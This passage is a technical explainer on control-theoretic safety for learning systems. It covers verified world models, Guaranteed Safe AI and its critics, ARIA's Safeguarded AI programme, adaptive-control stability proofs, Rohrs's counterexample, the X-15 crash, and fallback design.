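The scene pairs make a useful acceptance test for any such system. The engineer lists the hazards, makes pairs of images that differ only in one hazard, and checks that the filter's decision changes. In this experiment, the filter that used the world model's own encoding made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, while the filter that used the separate encoding was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs.

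### Verified world models as a basis for AI safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose to base the safety of advanced AI in general on a world model. They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, because tests cover only the situations someone tried. Their approach has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

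Unlike the world models above, this one doesn't have to be the model that the AI plans with. People should be able to inspect it, and it can include estimates of its own uncertainty. The AI may be as opaque as a neural-network policy behind a safety filter, as long as the verifier can check the AI's proposals.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to formal systems, not the physical world. The most important threats, such as an engineered virus, involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail for a proof. A proof about a physical device also holds only while the device matches its description, which someone has to keep checking.

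Nora Ammann, a co-author, replied to such criticisms in 2025. She argued that the guarantees are meant to be relative to a model and can be probabilistic, that the model needs to cover only the domain in which the AI operates, and that nobody has to verify the inside of a neural network.

The reply answers the charge that the proposal promises certainty, but it leaves the problem of how much uncertainty the model must include. In the earlier safety-filter example, the safe interval shrank as the error bound grew and disappeared once the bound exceeded 0.417. A realistic error bound for a model of a power converter may be well below such a limit. Nobody knows how to derive an error bound for a system that acts through people, and a model that accounted for this uncertainty would probably rule out every useful action. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for the catastrophes that motivated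 the proposal.

The largest research programme on the idea, on which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million, has since changed its emphasis. Dalrymple led the programme at first, and Ammann now directs it. According to Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the original version of early 2024 aimed to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA now describes the goal on its *Safeguarded AI* page as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical software and cyber-physical systems, meaning physical plants under computer control. ARIA's stated reason is that AI agents write software far faster than human engineers, while the ability to check it has not kept up.

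The objection about the physical world is weakest for software, because a program is itself a formal object. Once the program controls a plant, the proof again needs a bound on model error. According to the EA Crux Project, a wiki, the world model is still in the research phase: physics simulators exist, but nobody has fully verified them.

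## Keeping guarantees while learning continues during operation

The guarantees described so far apply to a controller that no longer changes. If it keeps learning during operation, every update creates a new closed loop that the old proof doesn't cover.

Proving each version of a controller stable on its own doesn't guarantee stability when the system switches between versions. For example, suppose one version moves the state (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0) and another moves it to (0, 2x₁). Either one alone brings every state to zero within two steps. But if they alternate, starting with the first, x₂ quadruples every two steps.

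An engineer can avoid this by finding one Lyapunov function that works for every version. Adaptive control, which adjusts a controller's parameters while the plant runs, instead includes the learning rule in the proof by treating the parameter estimates as part of the state.

### A basic adaptive law and its proof

Early adaptive controllers adjusted their gains by gradient descent on the tracking error. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) recounts how Lyapunov's method replaced gradient descent as the foundation for their design. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) dates the first Lyapunov-based designs to 1966, and full proofs for discrete-time schemes under some ideal conditions to the end of the 1970s.

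Suppose the engineer knows that the example plant has the form x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), without disturbances, but doesn't know that a = 1.2. Let â be the current estimate. A simple adaptive law is

u(t) = −â(t) x(t)

â(t+1) = â(t) + x(t) x(t+1) / (1 + x(t)²)

With this input, the model predicts a next state of zero, so x(t+1) is the prediction error. The second line moves the estimate in the direction that would have reduced this error, and the division prevents overshoot.

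For the proof, let ã = â − 1.2 be the error in the estimate. Substituting the plant's equation gives

x(t+1) = −ã(t) x(t) and ã(t+1) = ã(t) / (1 + x(t)²)

Let V = ã², the squared error in the estimate. A line of algebra shows that V falls at each step by at least x(t+1)²/(1 + x(t)²), so the error never grows. Since V can't fall below zero, these decreases must tend to zero, which forces the state to zero.

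From x = 1 with an initial estimate of 0, the next states are 1.2, 0.72, 0.18 and 0.03. The estimate rises to 0.60, 0.95 and 1.04, then stops changing because a state near zero provides almost no information about the coefficient. The loop is stable, but the controller never learns the true coefficient. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) shows the same behaviour for a continuous-time plant with one unknown coefficient. Brunke and colleagues add that adaptive controllers tend to overfit to the latest observations.

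### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the engineer knows the sign of the input's effect and the form of the dynamics, except for a few constant coefficients. If the real plant responds to −u, each correction pushes the state further from zero, and from x = 1 it goes to 1.2, 2.16 and 6.18.

The proof also requires zero disturbance. Suppose the estimate starts exactly right but a constant disturbance of 0.1 acts on the plant. Each prediction error then has the same sign as the state, so the law keeps raising the estimate. After about 230 steps the estimate passes 2.2, and the loop factor 1.2 − â falls below −1. The state then oscillates with growing amplitude, which drives the estimate back down. The loop recovers and the cycle, known as bursting, begins again. A short test would miss it because the loop looks healthy for the first 200 steps.

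Finally, the plant must contain no dynamics that the model leaves out. This was the assumption that caused the most trouble.

### The counterexample of Rohrs and co-authors

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein tested the newly proven adaptive laws on a plant that slightly violated this assumption. The model was dy/dt = −y + 2u. The true plant had an additional lag between input and output, with transfer function 229/(s² + 30s + 229). The lag's transients die out 15 times as fast as the model's, so an engineer would normally ignore the lag.

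With a fixed controller u = −ky, ignoring the dynamics that the model omits is harmless at moderate gains. The model is stable for every positive k, and the true plant is stable for every positive k up to 17. But nothing in the adaptive laws kept the gain below 17, because their proofs relied on a model that is stable at any positive gain.

Rohrs and his co-authors found two ways to make the loop unstable. In one, the reference signal that the plant should follow contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency the model's output lags the input by 86°, but the true plant's output lags by 180°, so it moves opposite to the input. For the adaptive law, this is much like having the wrong sign for the input's effect.

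In the other, the reference was constant and a small sine wave disturbed the output. The gains drifted slowly until the loop became unstable. A simplified case with a target of zero shows why. A standard law for this case is dk/dt = y², which can only raise the gain. I roughly calculate that a measurement disturbance of amplitude 0.5 at 16.1 radians per second would raise the gain above 17 after about 45 seconds.

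The theorems were correct, but small violations of their assumptions led to large losses of performance. A fixed controller with k = 5 would have had a comfortable margin against the same unmodelled lag, but adaptation used up that margin.

### The crash of the X-15

NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15 rocket planes between 1959 and 1968. One had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, whose designers had no proof that it would remain stable. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. It did not need accurate aerodynamic data, and it damped the aircraft's motions well during re-entry, when the effect of the control surfaces changes fastest.

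The method worked only if the absence of oscillation meant that the gain could go higher. But large commands could saturate the electronics, which kept the gain changer from detecting the oscillation, so it raised the gain past the critical value. The control surfaces then hit their maximum speed, and the oscillation sustained itself. On two flights, the pilot briefly lost control of the roll axis.

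On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft above 260,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Malfunction lights came on and the telemetry became erratic, but ground control kept telling Adams that he looked good. The aircraft slowly yawed off its heading. Adams had switched his main attitude display to a rarely used mode and probably misread it. Almost three minutes after the first arcing, he reported a spin.

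The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26° per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

Barshi and his co-authors attribute the start of the accident to the untested experiment, and conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it. But they attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads from the controller's oscillation. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillation, but evidence suggests that he forgot.

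In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin and developed the oscillation but, unlike the real one, didn't recover from the spin. It completed the manoeuvre when they used a modern adaptive controller instead.

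They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, which goes further than the evidence. The 80% loss of effectiveness is an assumption, and it is exactly the kind of fault that their controller's proof covers. The simulation also didn't include a pilot with a misleading display. The simulation does support the narrower claim that a controller designed for saturation and actuator faults can survive a fault that defeats the MH-96.

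### Dead zones, projection and leakage

All three standard repairs limit how far the estimate can drift, and each gives up part of the original guarantee.

With a dead zone, the learning law ignores prediction errors that a disturbance could have caused. If the engineer knows that disturbances stay within 0.1, the law for the example plant uses only the part of the error above 0.1, and a constant push of 0.1 no longer moves the estimate. However, the law no longer guarantees exact convergence. With an estimate of 0.2, the loop factor is 1, so the state can stay at 0.1 forever, even without a disturbance. The assumed disturbance limit also has to be about right, because a constant push of more than twice that limit carries the estimate past 2.2 again.

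*DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025) describes a design of this type, which raises its gain only while a Lyapunov function is above a threshold. In a simulation with a persistent disturbance, the gain didn't drift and the state converged to a neighbourhood of the target. However, the gain can never decrease, and the theory still assumes that the sign of the input's effect is known.

Projection keeps the estimate inside a range that the engineer believes contains the true value. If that range is 1.0 to 1.4, the drift stops at 1.4, where the loop is still stable. But every estimate in a range stabilises every plant in it only if the range is less than 1 wide, and then a single fixed gain would also stabilise all those plants. Over a wider range, projection limits the drift but does not by itself rule out bursts. Even so, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) prove in *Adaptive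 Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that projection keeps all signals bounded, for any reference signal, under a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes those in Rohrs's counterexample. Most earlier answers to the counterexample were qualitative or local.

Leakage pulls the estimate back towards a default value at every step. If leakage shrinks the estimate in the example law by 1% per step, the estimate settles at 1.13 under the constant disturbance of 0.1, and the loop stays stable. Without a disturbance, the estimate decays until the loop is about to diverge, and the state settles at 0.045 instead of zero. Leaking towards a good prior guess avoids this but makes the guarantee depend on that guess.

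Engineers can also restrict what adaptation can do. The Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, has a fixed-gain controller with an adaptive component on top. According to NASA (2015), this component raises the gain when the tracking error is excessive, lowers it when undesirable oscillations appear, and is directly tied to classical stability margins. NASA tested it on an F/A-18 jet in 2013, over more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's flight. VanZwieten (2017) reports that the component made the controller significantly more robust in test cases without harming performance under the conditions it was designed for. Because the fixed controller provides most of the control, engineers can analyse the loop with ordinary margins, but the design gives up some of the benefit of adaptation.

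### Good control produces uninformative data

When a controller uses a fixed gain to hold the state near its target, the data it produces aren't enough to estimate the plant's coefficients separately, as in the earlier least-squares example. To keep learning, the controller has to disturb the plant deliberately, which pushes the state away from its target. Alexander Feldbaum studied this conflict in the 1960s under the name dual control.

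Researchers measure the effect of this conflict by regret, the total extra cost after T steps compared with a controller that knew the plant from the start. On the example plant with unit noise and the cost x² + u², adding random inputs of variance s² raises the average cost by 2.95s². Smaller random inputs add less to the cost but leave a larger error in the estimated input coefficient. The best compromise is to shrink s² in proportion to 1/√t. The extra cost per step then also falls as 1/√t, and the regret grows as √T.

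A rough calculation gives a regret of about 2.5√T for this plant. After 10,000 steps the regret is 250, or 1.3% of the total cost, and after a million steps it is 0.13% of the total. Simchowitz and Foster proved that √T is the slowest possible growth rate for a general linear plant with unknown coefficients. With several inputs and states, the regret also grows in proportion to the number of inputs and to the square root of the number of states, up to logarithmic factors.

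Learning adds much less regret if the engineer already knows the input's effect. Guo describes an adaptive controller for this case whose only objective is to keep the state small. Its regret grows as log T, which is about 9 after 10,000 steps on the example plant with unit noise. The noise moves the state enough to reveal the one unknown coefficient, so the controller needs no random inputs.

The √T result assumes that the engineer starts with a controller that stabilises the plant. Without one, a state of 1 on the example plant grows to 9,100 in 50 steps, and the cost grows with the square of the state. Low regret also doesn't guarantee that the state stays within its limits, because regret is a total over the whole run, and a controller can break a limit early on and still keep that total low.

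### Exploring only where a proof already holds

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) presents a method that explores only inside a region of attraction it has already certified, and uses the new data to enlarge that region.

The method starts with a policy that stabilises a small region, a Lyapunov function V and a Gaussian process model of the plant. It checks on a grid of states whether V decreases for every plant inside the model's confidence band, with a margin to cover the states between grid points. The certified region is the largest set of states with V at most c that passes this check. The method then picks the state and input where the model is most uncertain, considering only pairs that will keep the next state in the region. After taking the measurement, it updates the model, improves the policy and certifies again.

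A simplified version on the example plant shows how the region grows. Suppose the plant has an extra unknown term g(x) whose slope is at most 1, the policy is u = −0.794x, and noise-free data show that g is zero for |x| up to 0.5. The loop is guaranteed to shrink |x| as long as |g(x)| is smaller than 0.594|x|. At a distance r beyond the data, |g(x)| can be at most r, so the certified region reaches to 1.23. If measurements at its two edges again show that g is zero, the region extends to 3.03. Widening the original region fivefold takes two rounds of measurements, or 13 if the slope limit is 5.

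Berkenkamp and his co-authors prove that, with high probability, the plant never leaves the certified region during learning. They trained a neural-network policy on a simulated inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell. The proof requires the initial stabilising policy and a known bound on the function's norm. This bound is the weak point of most Gaussian-process guarantees. The grid limits the method to a few state variables, and the plant must not change during learning, because the certificate relies on old measurements that would no longer describe it.

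### Stability without identifying the plant

Newer theory covers much more general models. In the controller studied in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026), each step refits a nonlinear model, which may be a neural network, to all past data and then chooses the input as if the model were exact. Li proves that the average squared tracking error converges to the noise variance, the lowest value any controller can achieve. The proof does not require random inputs or convergence of the parameters to their true values.

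It does require that the parameters lie in a known bounded set, that the predictions of any two models in the set differ by an amount that grows at most linearly with the state and input, and that some input can always bring the model's prediction to the reference. The bounded set matters even when the model fits perfectly. In Li's counterexample, every model contains a narrow bump at an unknown position. At each step, the estimator can place the bump at the current state, where it has no data yet. This fits all past data exactly, but the input that should cancel the imaginary bump doubles the state. The estimator then moves the bump to the new state, and the state doubles again. Restricting the bump's position to a bounded range prevents this, much as projection does for simpler laws.

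Convergence can be very slow. With d parameters and well-behaved noise, the excess error after T steps shrinks roughly as T to the power −2/(d+2), and Li shows that this rate can't be improved in general for this controller. Halving the excess therefore takes 64 times as many steps with 10 parameters and about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many with 100. For a realistic neural network, the theorem guarantees stability but doesn't guarantee learning at a useful speed.

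Li also allows for unmodelled dynamics. If they are below some threshold, the loop stays stable with a leftover tracking error. The laws in Rohrs's counterexample lacked this kind of guarantee. However, a larger network may approximate the plant better but also lower the threshold, and nobody has worked out how the two effects balance. The guarantee also concerns averages, so it allows occasional large excursions, and constraints still need a safety filter.

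### Plants that change over time

An adaptive controller has to forget old data to keep up with worn bearings, ageing batteries and shifting loads, but forgetting makes its estimates noisier. Suppose the example plant's coefficient drifts by 0.0001 per step and both noise and state have unit variance. An estimate from the last N samples then has a random error of about 1/√N and a lag error of 0.00005N. The best window is about 585 steps and leaves a typical error of 0.05. More data can't reduce this error, so every error bound has to include it.

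For sudden changes, Guo gives an exact limit. Suppose the coefficient jumps back and forth between two values that differ by D, with probability p at each step, and the controller can't observe the jumps directly. Some feedback law can stabilise the plant if and only if

D² p(1 − p) < 1

The two values can differ by up to 10 if the coefficient jumps with probability 1% per step, but only by up to 2 if it is as likely to jump as to stay. No controller, including one that learns, can therefore handle frequent, unpredictable jumps between values that are further apart than this.

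### Detecting a change

An engineer can detect many changes from the prediction errors, but how quickly depends on the test. Suppose the example plant runs with the fixed gain 0.794 and its coefficient rises from 1.2 to 1.5. The loop remains stable, and the variance of the prediction errors rises by only 18%. Detecting this rise at three standard deviations takes about 560 steps. A test for correlation between the errors and the state x takes about 50, because the change adds 0.3x to each error.

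Better control makes the change harder to detect. With a gain of 1.2, which keeps the state closer to zero, the correlation test needs about 90 steps to detect it.

The threshold also has to suit the length of operation. In a loop that runs 100 times a second, a three-standard-deviation test on every block of 50 steps raises a false alarm about every three minutes, so operators are likely to ignore it. At five standard deviations, the test needs about 140 steps but raises a false alarm about once a month.

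### Falling back in time

A statistical test is too slow for a sudden failure. Suppose the example plant's actuator can deliver at most 0.5, so it can recover any state below 2.5 when there are no disturbances. If the learned controller fails at x = 1 and outputs zero, the state reaches 2.49 after five steps. A fallback that takes over any later can't recover it. The fallback therefore has to take over when the state approaches the edge of its certified region, as in a safety filter, and the statistical test can only give an early warning.

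The fallback should be a fixed controller with its own proof, and it shouldn't depend on the sensor or estimate that triggered the alarm. Barshi and his co-authors list the lack of a backup source of reliable information at high altitude as a contributing factor in the X-15 accident. Switching to the fallback should also disengage the adaptive part automatically, because Adams, the X-15's pilot, had to remember to do it during an emergency.

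Learning has to stop whenever its data become misleading, for example when an actuator saturates or a sensor signals a fault. Dydek and his co-authors handle saturation less drastically, with a controller that calculates how much of the tracking error comes from the actuator limits and adapts only to the rest.

Someone also has to decide in advance which warnings end the mission. On Adams's flight, ground control had erratic telemetry, two malfunction lights and a report of failed dampers before the spin, but continued with the experiments. A written rule could require an abort if the estimate reaches the edge of its allowed range, if prediction errors exceed their bound, or if the filter finds no allowed input.

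After a fallback, the engineer has to find out which assumption failed and certify the updated learned controller again before it resumes, even if the alarm has stopped. If the system switches back automatically, it may alternate between two controllers that each stabilize the plant on their own, and the example at the start of this section shows how that can make the plant diverge.
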